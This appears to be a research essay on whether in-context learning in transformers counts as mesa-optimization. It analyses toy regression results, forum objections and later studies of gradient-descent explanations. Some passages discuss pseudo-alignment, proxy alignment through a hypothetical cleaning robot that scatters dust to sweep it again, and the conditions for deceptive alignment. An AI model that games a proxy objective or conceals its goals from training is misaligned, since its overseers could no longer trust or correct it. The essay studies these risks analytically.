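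Strictly requiring that the objective be replaceable would also exclude programs that engineers ordinarily call optimizers. For example, neither a hand-written program for least-squares regression nor the solver in MesaNet can minimize absolute error instead. Nostalgebraist could consistently accept this and say that such programs are closer to calculators than to the optimizers in the 2019 paper. But that would go beyond the published definition, which requires an objective inside the system and does not require that it be replaceable.

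Nostalgebraist's point also affects what the result can explain. A layer with a fixed objective can't account for in-context learning in real transformers if that learning involves working out the objective from the prompt. The result may be relevant if the objective is always the same, perhaps the loss the language model was trained on. Blaine raised the same problem in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, asking how GPT determines the loss from a prompt in ordinary language.

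### How much of a circuit may change?

In his post, Chan found it sensible to define an optimizer as a retargetable search process, one that can be given a different objective, and linked to a comment by Nostalgebraist. But he was unsure what would qualify. He imagined a transformer circuit that could switch between three objectives (squared error, absolute error and the largest single error) depending on the prompt, and asked whether that would be enough. He also asked about a case where the prompt had no influence, but changing one parameter inside the network switched the objective, and how much of a circuit one could change before it became a new circuit.

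For the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4), his three objectives lead to different first steps:

| Objective | What the two examples contribute | Weight after one step | Prediction for an input of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 and 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Absolute error | 1 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Largest error | 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The last row uses only the error on the worst-fitting example, with no averaging over the two. With enough suitably small steps, all three would approach a weight of 2 here, because it fits both examples exactly. When no weight fits every example exactly, the best weight can depend on which error is minimized. If three examples all have an input of 1 and outputs of 2, 2 and 8, the best weight is 4 for the squared error, 2 for the absolute error and 5 for the largest error.

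It isn't hard to design a circuit that switches between the first two. An MLP in front of the attention layer can approximate the sign of each output, and from a starting weight of 0 this gives the sign of the error. Let a number $s$ between 0 and 1 set the mixture, so that example $i$ contributes

$$(1-s)\,y_i + s\,\operatorname{sign}(y_i).$$

The circuit predicts 3 when $s = 0$ and 0.9 when $s = 1$. At $s = 0.5$ it predicts 1.95, the result of a gradient step on the average of the two losses. The keys, queries and attention sum are the same in all three cases. Giving the circuit a new objective requires no weight changes if $s$ comes from the prompt, and a change to one number if $s$ is a parameter.

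Nostalgebraist could reply that this circuit contains only two fixed formulas and a dial, and that a third objective would just add a third formula. But a circuit that accepts enough objectives would eventually be hard to distinguish from one that optimizes whatever objective it is given. Chan suggested there might be no clear cutoff, just as there is none for "agent" or "deceptive alignment", and otherwise left the matter to future work.

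He did mention a definition that could make the requirement a matter of degree. It comes from a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues on goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They counted a model as capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well, through a better prompt or a little more training, much faster than training a model from scratch. By the same standard, an optimizer would be retargetable to the extent that giving it a new objective takes less work than building another optimizer. The bare attention layer would then be highly retargetable to new data but not at all retargetable to minimizing absolute error.

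This standard suits the original safety concern. The maze agent that heads for red objects is worrying because it can navigate skillfully while pursuing the wrong aim. But a system whose aim can be changed is not necessarily an optimizer in the 2019 sense. For example, a thermostat has a dial that sets its target temperature, but it controls the temperature without searching through possible options.

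Large networks may not fit either picture neatly. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably relies on rules of thumb, many of them learned from long searches in earlier games, rather than searching through a tree of moves. Such a player approximates an optimizer without being one. According to the essay, current networks are probably similar, with a messy collection of heuristics and some search-like abilities. A system like this would be hard to redirect to a new goal. A grandmaster who had to lose as quickly as possible would probably need more than a second per move, because the old rules of thumb all aim at winning. The one-layer network is much cleaner, since it carries out its gradient step almost exactly, but its weights also contain the results of earlier optimization, and it has little room to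 use them for anything else.

### One argument fewer against learned optimizers

Dalrymple agreed with the objection about consequences. He wrote that the mesa-optimizers in the paper were not consequentialists, since they optimized how well an internal representation fitted the data in the prompt. He then restated his view that the result contributed to arguments about deceptive alignment by removing the doubt that training would ever produce an internal optimization algorithm. Some people had thought such an algorithm would be inefficient, ineffective or not the sort of solution that training favors. The result did not address the argument that training might favor algorithms that optimize only for accurate beliefs over ones that optimize for consequences.

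This claim is much easier to defend than the headline claim. Hubinger and colleagues had explained why gradient descent might have trouble reaching a learned optimizer. It changes a network in small steps, so there has to be a path to the optimizer along which performance improves more or less steadily. An optimization algorithm might be so complex that it doesn't help at all until a large part of it is in place. This obstacle hardly exists in the 2022 experiments, because a single layer performs a useful step and further layers can improve on it.

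The same fact limits how far the result generalizes. Another reader on the forum pointed out that attention is by default close to a gradient step, so the layers don't each have to discover optimization from scratch. Other optimization algorithms could still be extremely hard to learn. A planner, for instance, has to represent possible actions, predict where they lead and compare the results, and attention doesn't provide most of this by default.

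Hubinger and colleagues also seem to have had something slower in mind. They offered the "speculative conjecture" that neither the shallowest nor the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A single attention layer is about as shallow as a transformer gets, and a gradient step is the best solution to the regression task that one layer of linear attention can implement. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about exact solutions by Boolean circuits. But anyone who counts the layer as a mesa-optimizer has to accept that a mesa-optimizer can be the fast, simple option. For cases like this one, that weakens the 2019 argument that time pressure would discourage mesa-optimizers.

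Dalrymple expected that someone would eventually find consequentialist mesa-optimizers as well, though to his knowledge nobody had yet. He thought they would turn up in Decision Transformers, which learn from records of states, actions and rewards and choose actions given a desired total reward.

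## Where the two meanings part: the objective, the task and the place of the optimizer

The forum dispute was mostly about whether a gradient step makes an attention layer an optimizer. Even if it does, Hubinger and colleagues had a more specific kind of optimizer in mind. They meant a whole network that its developers had trained for some other task, and whose objective might differ from the training objective. The in-context experiments match these three features of the 2019 account to very different degrees.

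### Error on the context, error on the query

The 2022 experiments involve two squared errors. Take a prompt with $N$ examples and a query $x_q$ whose correct answer is $y_q$. A linear model with weights $W$ then has

$$L_{\text{context}}(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{query}}(W) = \lVert Wx_q - y_q\rVert^2 .$$

Training adjusts the transformer's own weights to reduce the average query error over many prompts. The gradient step inside the layer reduces the context error on one prompt. The layer can't compute the query error, because the prompt doesn't contain $y_q$, so it uses the context error as a stand-in. Von Oswald and colleagues use "in-context data" and "training data" interchangeably, and "query" and "test data" too, so the context error relates to the query error as training error relates to test error.

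The context error works well as a stand-in if the same function produced the examples and the query, and there are enough examples. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the prompt's only example is (1, 0) with output 2. The weights (2, 0) and (2, 5) both fit this example exactly, so both have zero context error, but they give different predictions of 0 and 5 for a query of (0, 1).

The two errors also favor slightly different layers, even on prompts like those in training. Take the smallest version of the task, with one example per prompt and inputs that are single numbers between −1 and 1, all equally likely. After one step from zero with learning rate $\eta$, the small model still lacks a fraction $1 - \eta x^2$ of the correct weight. The learning rates that minimize the average query error and the average context error are

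$$\eta_{\text{query}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x^4]} = \frac{1/3}{1/5} = \frac{5}{3}, \qquad \eta_{\text{context}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{1/5}{1/7} = \frac{7}{5}.$$

The training loss measures only the error on the query, so training leads to a step length of 5/3. The layer's step is in the direction that reduces the context error, but its length leaves that error about 19% higher than the lowest value a single step could reach.

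In the autoregressive experiments of 2023, the mesa-objective also differs from the training loss. The mesa-objective is computed on the transitions so far, while the training loss measures the error in predicting the next one.

### Reversing the query

The next case uses the same layer but a different correct answer. The context still follows $y = 2x$, with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), but the scorer uses $y = -2x$ for the query, so the correct answer for an input of 3 is −6. The table compares this with the ordinary case and with a prompt whose example inputs are three times as large. The learning rate is 0.2 throughout, and the small model starts from a weight of 0.

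| Prompt and scoring | Context error before and after one step | Prediction for 3 | Squared query error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query follows the context (answer 6) | 5 → 1.25 | 3 | 36 → 9 |
| Query reversed (answer −6) | 5 → 1.25 | 3 | 36 → 81 |
| Examples (3, 6) and (6, 12), answer 6 | 45 → 551.25 | 27 | 36 → 441 |

With the query reversed, the layer fits the context exactly as well as before, but this fit makes its answer worse. A second layer would reduce the context error to about 0.31 and raise the query error to about 110. A perfect fit to the context would give a query error of 144.

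Anyone who accepts that the layer has an objective should probably call this pseudo-alignment, since the context error and the query error agreed in training and no longer do. The case also fits a subtype that Hubinger and colleagues called proxy alignment, in which the system optimizes something that correlates with the base objective during training. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that optimizes the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. This keeps the floor clean in training, but if the robot later gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again, it will do so.

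Unlike the layer, the robot acts on the world to get more of what it counts. To do something similar, the layer would have to influence its own prompts, perhaps so that they contained only zeros, which a weight of 0 already fits. But it takes the examples as given, computes one prediction and stops. It is even further from deceptive alignment, the form that worried Hubinger and colleagues most. They thought a deceptively aligned system must have an objective that extends across weight updates, have some model of the objective that training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to eventually go away. The layer's context error covers a single prompt, and nothing in the layer represents its training.

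The example is also a slightly unfair test of the layer. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the scorer has reversed the rule, so even a perfect statistician would give the wrong answer, whereas the maze agent could have recognized the blue door and gone to it. Someone who supplies two examples of doubling also presumably wants the next number doubled, so the layer did what the user intended and the fault lies in the scoring rule. A fairer version would put a marker in the prompt that means "the query follows the opposite rule". If the marker had never appeared in training, the layer would not have learned to respond to it, and the failure would be more like the one with the red doors, although the result would still be only a wrong number.

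Models often behave as intended only on their training data, and this can happen without an optimizer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* compares the mismatch between a mesa-objective and the training loss to a classifier that learned to label white animals as dogs, a rule that had worked on its training images. Pseudo-alignment, as described in 2019, differed because the system would use its skill to pursue the wrong objective.

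### Failing at its own objective

The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. A learning rate of 0.2 is too high for the larger inputs, so the step takes the weight from 0 to 9 when it should be 2. The query error rises, and the context error rises to about twelve times its starting value, so the layer fails at its own objective as well as at the task. The same failure occurred when von Oswald and colleagues tested their trained layer on inputs beyond the training range.

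The reversed query is closer to goal misgeneralization, which *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still defines partly by the capabilities an agent keeps. An oversized step isn't goal misgeneralization, because the capability itself breaks down. The shortfall that Zheng and colleagues found isn't either, because their layer couldn't use even a perfectly faithful context.

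The 2023 experiments contain a case in which the two objectives separate without anyone arranging it. When the seven-layer transformer received regression prompts, it also learned from the meaningless pairs that join an output $y_i$ to the next input $x_{i+1}$. Some arithmetic shows how much damage this can do. The inputs have variance 1 in every coordinate, and so do the outputs, because the matrix $W^*$ that links them preserves length. If a long prompt has $N$ examples, least squares on all the pairs gives approximately

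$$\hat{W} \approx \left(N W^* + 0\right)\left(N I + N I\right)^{-1} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^* .$$

The meaningless pairs add nothing to the first bracket on average but double the second. The fitted model therefore predicts half the correct answer, and a longer prompt doesn't correct this.

In the 2024 revision of the paper, von Oswald and colleagues also trace early ascent to these pairs. Early ascent, which researchers had already seen and named in large language models, is a brief rise in error at the start of a prompt before the error falls. Least squares fitted to all the pairs shows the same rise.

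This is the closest thing in these papers to pseudo-alignment. The network runs its fitting procedure competently, but on a training set it has put together wrongly for the new task. The tuned separator helped without any change to the network's weights.

### What recent studies measure

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that directly tests whether an in-context learner's inner objective differs from its training objective. Several studies come close by changing the prompts after training.

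The most relevant paper, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), compares two ideal predictors for noisy regression prompts. The first, ridge regression, is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and it minimizes the training loss if every prompt brings a new task. If training uses only a finite set of tasks, the second predictor does better. It averages the answers those tasks would give, weighting each by the task's probability given the examples. Suppose the only training tasks were $y = 2x$ and $y = -x$, the noise has variance 1, and a new prompt contains nine examples that all have an input of 1 and an output of 5. Ridge regression gives a weight of 4.5, while the second predictor gives about 2, the weight of the nearest training task.

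In such a setting, fitting the context and minimizing the training loss are different aims even on the training prompts. A network that ran ridge regression on every prompt would do slightly worse in training than one that specialized in the training tasks, but much better on new tasks. This reverses the usual worry about a mesa-objective, because departing from the training objective makes the network more useful on other tasks. But the comparison concerns only predictions, so it doesn't establish that either network contains a particular objective.

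Other work measures how well performance holds up when the task changes. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for the error of linear attention when the test tasks have a different covariance from the training tasks, and from it a measure that also predicts the performance of nonlinear transformers. They found that more diverse training tasks can improve or harm test performance, depending on how well the two distributions match. "Alignment" here means that match and does not refer to a model's goals. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that in-context regression can stay accurate under certain shifts of this kind. Both papers study the error on the query, which can rise because the inner procedure works badly or because it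 works well on the wrong problem.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed when the distribution of prompts changed, in a way that suggested they had memorized features of the training data rather than learned a general algorithm. If so, those networks may have no general fitting process whose objective could differ from the training objective. The failure is evidence that they had not learned least squares, which should cope with such changes. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, which also fails when the inputs change, as the table shows.

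A direct test would hold the context fixed, vary the rule for the query, and measure which error shrinks from layer to layer. This should be feasible for linear attention, because in the 2022 construction every layer stores each example's remaining error at that example's position.

### Trained to learn

Hubinger and colleagues set aside meta-optimization, where the task itself is to optimize. They said the resulting model was a kind of learned optimizer, but not the kind their paper was about. In the 2022 experiments, every prompt is a small learning problem. Von Oswald and colleagues described the training as meta-learning, and running the trained model on a prompt as learning a task.

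On this reading, training is the meta-optimizer and the gradient step inside the layer is the base optimizer, which produces the small model $W$. On the mesa-optimization reading, the computation is the same but each label is one level lower, so training is the base optimizer and the layer is the mesa-optimizer.

Von Oswald and colleagues later conceded much of the point. In the 2024 revision of *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms*, they wrote that such a set-up has "forced" in-context learning, so it is no longer emergent. They put their own 2022 paper in this category.

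Still, the training loss scored only the predicted number, so a network that reached the same number without optimization would have done equally well. Hubinger and colleagues also allowed for this sort of case, writing that researchers could do meta-learning by trying to make use of mesa-optimization. They expected that producing a mesa-optimizer with the methods of 2019 would probably take "an artificial setup specifically designed to induce mesa-optimization". A stream of random regression problems fits that description quite well.

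So I don't think the exclusion settles whether the label applies. It matters more for what we can conclude from the experiments. A network that learns when trained only on learning problems is weak evidence about what happens when developers train a network to play chess.

The autoregressive experiments only partly answer this objection. They have no separate query, and the network predicts whatever comes next, so the training procedure looks more like a language model's. But the network still has to learn from each sequence, because every sequence has its own matrix.

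### The network, or something inside it

Hubinger and colleagues applied "mesa-optimizer" to the network as a whole and warned against picturing a subagent inside it. The 2022 abstract is consistent with this, but the introduction to the same paper describes an optimizer "within" a network. In the 2024 revision, von Oswald and colleagues use the term for a learning mechanism that spans several layers. In MesaNet, each attention head has its own mesa-objective.

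A mechanism that fits a matrix to a few vectors is still not a subagent with goals of its own in the sense that the warning was about. In 2019 the mesa-objective was also supposed to determine what the network does after training. When the optimizer is only one component of the network, its objective doesn't determine that, because the network's behavior also depends on how the other components use the optimizer's result.

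The 2022 construction illustrates how two networks can contain the same optimizer, with the same objective, and give opposite answers. Its last operation reverses the sign of the number at the query's position. Without that operation, the layer would take the same gradient step on the same context error, but the network would answer the query of 3 with −3 instead of 3. Under the reversed scoring, its squared error would be 9 instead of 81.

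The two meanings also differ in what the objective evaluates. For Hubinger and colleagues, it was a criterion for choosing among outputs. In in-context learning, the context error is the criterion for choosing $W$, which the layer then applies to the query to produce an output, without ever scoring the prediction itself. One could reply that $W$ is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a policy, and their formula for a mesa-optimizer does describe a choice among policies.

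### An optimizer put there on purpose

The mesa-layer is the furthest from the 2019 worry about unintended optimization, because its designers wrote the solver. Hubinger and colleagues had discussed designs of this kind as hard-coded optimization. They suggested that a system might have less need to develop its own optimizer if programmers supplied the optimization algorithm and the trained part supplied only the objective. MesaNet divides the work in almost exactly this way, so in the 2019 terms the mesa-layer looks more like a precaution against mesa-optimization than an instance of it.

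Von Oswald and colleagues did not fully specify the problem each head solves, because training also determines how much weight each pair gets. Suppose a head receives the conflicting pairs (1, 2) and (1, −2). With a negligible penalty, the solver returns 0 if the pairs have equal weight and about 1.6 if training gives the second pair a tenth of the weight of the first.

Hubinger and colleagues also saw this limit. They thought hard-coding the optimization might remove some sources of pseudo-alignment, since developers could then specify or train the objective directly. But they warned that training data would still not fully determine a learned objective in new situations. They still called a system with hard-coded optimization a "mesa-optimizer", so their usage was less strict than their emphasis on unplanned optimizers suggests.

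### How much room the 2019 definition leaves

The best argument for continuity is that the 2019 definition has fairly few requirements. It doesn't require the mesa-objective to differ from the base objective. If it did, the term "robustly aligned mesa-optimizer" would be a contradiction. Later writers have sometimes narrowed the concept. *Institutional AI*, for example, describes mesa-optimization as learned models becoming optimizers whose objectives diverge from the training goals. Applied strictly, this description would make the attention layer a mesa-optimizer when someone reversed the rule for the query, even though nothing inside the layer had changed. The 2019 definition avoids this problem because it depends only on what the system computes.

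The definition also leaves open what an optimizer searches through, since its list of possibilities ends with "or similar". If the network weights that training searches through count, it would be hard to justify excluding the weights of a small linear model on principle.

Chan's side of the argument can also draw on Hubinger and colleagues' footnote about Universal Planning Networks. The footnote's other example is TreeQN, an agent that searches through a tree of possible futures as part of estimating how good an action is. Their claim that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms relies on two papers, RL² and work by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues on learning how to do gradient descent. They end the footnote by saying that optimization might in principle occur in any sufficiently expressive learned system.

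Read on its own, the footnote comes close to supporting the in-context sense. A transformer that has learned to take gradient steps is a more thoroughly examined case of the same thing, since von Oswald and colleagues could compare its weights with a known algorithm. But a little later in the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues cite Andrychowicz's work again, this time as an example of the meta-optimization that they are not interested in. The two citations are compatible if the footnote's point is only that learned optimization algorithms showed one part of a fully learned planner to be possible. The paper was about the planner itself, which would use that part to choose its actions.

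The 2022 experiments also agree with the 2019 prediction that varied tasks would favor mesa-optimization, since the layer came to resemble gradient descent only when it trained on enough different problems. This is only mild support for the 2019 account, because von Oswald and colleagues hadn't set out to test the prediction and the ordinary theory of overfitting would predict much the same result.

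## Whether large language models learn in context by gradient descent

Dalrymple wrote that mesa-optimizers are real "in practice", but the evidence came from small networks that von Oswald and colleagues had trained on regression problems. Whether this holds for the language models people use depends on how those models learn from a prompt. Researchers' claims about this vary widely in strength. The weakest is that one can write attention as an update to a set of weights, which algebra alone can show. A stronger claim is that a prompt changes a trained model as a gradient step would, which requires measurements to test. The strongest is that the model runs an optimization algorithm. Good evidence for that would be finding the algorithm's steps inside the network, as von Oswald and colleagues did in a single layer.

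### Language models as "meta-optimizers"

In December 2022, Dai, Sun and colleagues argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that ready-made language models learn in context by gradient descent. They called a trained GPT model a "meta-optimizer", meaning that it computes updates from the examples in the prompt and applies them to itself.

Their argument uses the same algebra as the 2022 construction, in which a gradient step on a linear model takes the form of linear attention, with errors as values and inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues read this equivalence backward. In a prompt with examples, attention draws on the tokens of the query text and on the tokens of the examples. If one drops the softmax and the scaling, the output splits into two parts:

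$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{query text}} v_j\,(k_j^{\top}q) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{examples}} v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q) = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q .$$

$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the matrix the layer would apply without any examples (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning), and $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ is what the examples add to it. Dai and colleagues called the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients" and concluded that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning.

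This rewriting works for any linear attention layer, even an untrained one, so the values need not be errors. If a query text contributes a weight of 2 and two example tokens contribute 3 and 1, the weight rises from 2 to 6 whether or not the 3 and the 1 reflect an error. In a blog post that discussed both this paper and the one by von Oswald and colleagues, Blaine complained that on this reading every transformer performs "meta-gradient" descent. Blaine compared this to calling a rock in a pipe an optimizer and then worrying that it might try to reduce the flow of water everywhere on Earth. The bottle cap example in the 2019 paper raises the same problem.

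### Measuring the resemblance

Dai and colleagues also reported measurements, which are harder to dismiss. They tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets, mostly for sentiment. They ran each model without examples, with up to 32 examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the same examples. The fine-tuning was unusual in that it changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt.

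| What they compared | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt also achieved | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Direction of the change in attention outputs (cosine) | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Attention weights within the query text (cosine) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of the example tokens by attention (correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

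A model that is usually right will share most of another model's correct answers, so the first row is less impressive than it looks. On one set of movie reviews, the smaller model with examples in its prompt correctly classified 92.7% of all reviews and 91.8% of those whose classification fine-tuning had corrected.

Blaine had a similar objection to the comparison with random changes. A random change usually makes a model worse, while prompting and fine-tuning both make it better. Helpful changes may resemble each other more than they resemble noise, however they come about. Blaine also noted that some of the similarities the paper lists, such as the order of the examples and the restriction to keys and values, came from how Dai and colleagues set up the fine-tuning. The attention scores were also well below Blaine's standard, a cosine similarity of 1. The highest for any dataset was 0.687,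 and it was already 0.687 before fine-tuning, which makes it even weaker evidence than Blaine suggested.

The accuracy figures also suggest a difference between prompting and fine-tuning. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model was right 55% of the time without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in its prompt. If prompting is implicit fine-tuning, it is unclear why it raised accuracy by more than twice as much. Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design, because Dai and colleagues chose the examples that worked best in the prompt and then used the same ones for fine-tuning.

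Finally, Dai and colleagues used the analogy to modify attention. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, a running average of past gradients, so they added a running average of past values to attention. In models with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, which they acknowledge was already known to help language models. It could therefore have raised accuracy even if attention had nothing to do with gradient descent.

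### A control with random weights

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the measurements on a model of the smaller size and, as a control, on a transformer with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. Any similarity this control model showed between prompting and fine-tuning could not be due to what they called, citing the 2019 paper, "a learned form of mesa-optimization".

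They first corrected the measures. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before working out how it changed, and this can make unrelated changes look alike. Suppose the original output is $z$, and prompting and fine-tuning add two random vectors $r$ and $r'$, at right angles to $z$ and to each other and $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$. Both new outputs are then twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the two changes point along $r - z$ and $r' - z$, and their similarity is

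$$\frac{(r-z)^{\top}(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

So two changes with nothing in common can score 0.25, which is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102. Deutch and colleagues also compared changes in attention weights instead of the weights themselves, and this average fell from 0.435 to 0.267.

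The trained and random models both averaged about 0.09 across the five datasets on the corrected measure for attention outputs. Deutch and colleagues concluded that untrained models scored at least as well as trained ones. That conclusion is too strong for the other measure, on which the trained model averaged 0.22 and the random one 0.15. But 0.22 is still low, and training accounts for only part of it.

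Deutch and colleagues also had a structural reason to doubt the comparison between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. When fine-tuning updates the same layer, the gradient also depends on later layers, because it measures how changing that layer would affect the final output. A prompt can't reproduce this in one pass. They therefore tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using only the error in that layer's own next-token prediction. This raised the similarity of the output changes from 0.102 to 0.167 and that of the attention changes from 0.267 to 0.336. They called the results mixed and could not rule out side effects of the new method, such as its larger updates.

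Deutch and colleagues' most useful observation may be that researchers were using "gradient descent" for two procedures. Dai and colleagues meant training the transformer itself, whose gradient is extremely complicated, while von Oswald and colleagues meant fitting a small linear model, whose gradient is a short formula that one attention layer can compute. The low scores count against the idea that prompting imitates the training of the whole transformer, but they do not settle whether some layers of a language model fit a small model to the prompt. Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a transformer can in principle train a smaller transformer during its forward pass, but Deutch and colleagues knew of no sign that real models do so.

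### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected to extending the results from toy networks to language models. The toy results support the hypothesis that, for a given task, some weights exist with which a transformer learns by gradient descent. A different hypothesis is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in every model that ordinary language training produces, and for every well-defined task. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that this second hypothesis might be too strong. A single counterexample would refute it, but models could still learn by gradient descent on some tasks.

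In one argument, they compare the weights that the 2022 construction needs with those of LLaMA, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights. At that size, the construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, but LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because applying the same rotation to all keys and queries makes many of the zeros nonzero without changing any attention score. Their question about the learning rate is harder to answer, because the construction divides by the number of examples, and it is unclear how fixed weights would adjust for this when the number changes from prompt to prompt.

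Their main argument is about the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all examples before it takes a step, so their order makes no difference. Suppose two examples both have an input of 1 and their outputs are 2 and 4. Starting from a weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, one step moves the weight to 1.5 in either order. If gradient descent instead takes a step after each example, the weight ends at 2.5 when the 4 comes last and at 2 when the 2 comes last.

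Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight news articles labeled with their topics as examples, in ten different orders, and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied considerably more than after fine-tuning on the same examples in the same orders, whether by ordinary gradient descent or by either of two versions that process the examples in small batches. Two other language models, GPT-J and Qwen-7B, behaved similarly.

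Deutch and colleagues replied that the problem largely goes away if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as it did in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. Shen and colleagues had tested such versions and found them less sensitive to order than prompting. But they fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, checked the results every 20 passes, and found that the effect of order faded as training went on. A single pass would have been the fairest comparison, because a model reads its prompt only once.

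The test rules out that LLaMA's answers come from exact gradient descent on all the examples together, but it doesn't rule out the algorithms from the studies of next-token prediction. In those networks each position can use only earlier positions, so the output of a stack of layers may depend on the order of the examples even if every layer takes a gradient step.

Shen and colleagues also compared the model's predictions after prompting and after fine-tuning, on four datasets and with one to eight examples. They measured accuracy and how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared. Predictions from two prompts with the same examples in a different order agreed more with each other than with the fine-tuned model's predictions. However, fine-tuned models from different learning rates and stages of training mostly agreed little among themselves too, which makes their poor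 agreement with prompting less surprising.

A more informative difference is how many examples the two methods need. LLaMA named the topic of a news article correctly 42% of the time after fine-tuning on eight examples and 69% after 512. On movie reviews, its accuracy rose from 49% to 75%. Shen and colleagues reported that prompting reached comparable accuracy with only a few examples. They suggested that the model recognizes the task from the examples and then relies on what it already knows, which Demski had called task location.

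They couldn't test every part of the network that might serve as the small inner model, so they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, either in the middle of LLaMA or near its end, and found similar gaps. This only roughly approximates the 2022 mechanism, in which the inner model learns through changes in the activations while the transformer's weights stay the same.

### Other explanations

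The idea that a model recognizes a familiar task has a precise version. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning as Bayesian inference over tasks that the model picked up in training. As in regression with a finite set of training tasks, the ideal prediction is a weighted average over the tasks $t$:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{examples}) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\; p(t \mid \text{examples}).$$

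If two tasks start out equally likely, and each example is four times as probable under one of them, three examples raise that task's probability to 64/65, or about 98%. This would explain why a few examples can be enough, and why prompting needs far fewer examples than fine-tuning. It would not settle how the model computes its answer. For some regression problems, the Bayesian answer is the same as the penalized least-squares answer, which gradient descent can also find.

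One proposed mechanism for in-context learning is induction heads, the attention heads that perform the lookup Olsson and colleagues found in language models. In larger models, they may also match patterns that are similar but not identical. A prompt with examples contains many repeated patterns, so induction heads could produce much of this learning without computing a loss or fitting a small model.

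In 2023, two groups, led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd, suggested that the model compresses the examples into a single vector, called a task vector or function vector, which then steers the model toward the task. If the vector selects an ability the model already has, using it is much more like setting a switch than like training. But the model must still compute the vector from the examples, and it could do that by optimization or by a simpler method.

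A further rival keeps the optimizer but replaces gradient descent. Fu and colleagues (2023) argued that transformers learn linear regression by something like Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For least squares, the difficult part is to invert a matrix. With an ordinary number $s$ in its place, Newton's method improves a guess $m$ at $1/s$ by the rule

$$m \leftarrow m\,(2 - sm), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad 1 - sm \ \text{ becomes } \ (1 - sm)^2 .$$

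If $s = 5$ and the first guess is 0.1, the relative error is 0.5, and the next three steps reduce it to 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.004. A method that halves the error at every step would need seven steps to reach 0.004. Fu and colleagues found that transformers improved much faster than gradient descent. This fits GD++ and the preconditioning in the next-token studies, which also correct for curvature. If Fu and colleagues are right, the phrase "by gradient descent" is wrong for these networks, but "optimizer" may still be right. Like the 2022 result, their evidence comes from toy regression problems, so it leaves open whether language models work the same way.

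### Updates that the model never computes

The most general rewriting of a prompt as a weight update came in 2025. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a token without the context and $a_C$ its output with the context. They proved that one gets the same result by leaving out the context and adding this matrix to $W$:

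$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

The proof is one line, since multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W(a_C - a)$, the difference between $Wa_C$ and $Wa$. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, $a$ is (2, 0) and the context changes it to (2, 3). Then $\Delta W$ has a single nonzero entry of 1.5, and applying $W + \Delta W$ to (2, 0) gives (2, 3), the same result as applying $W$ to (2, 3).

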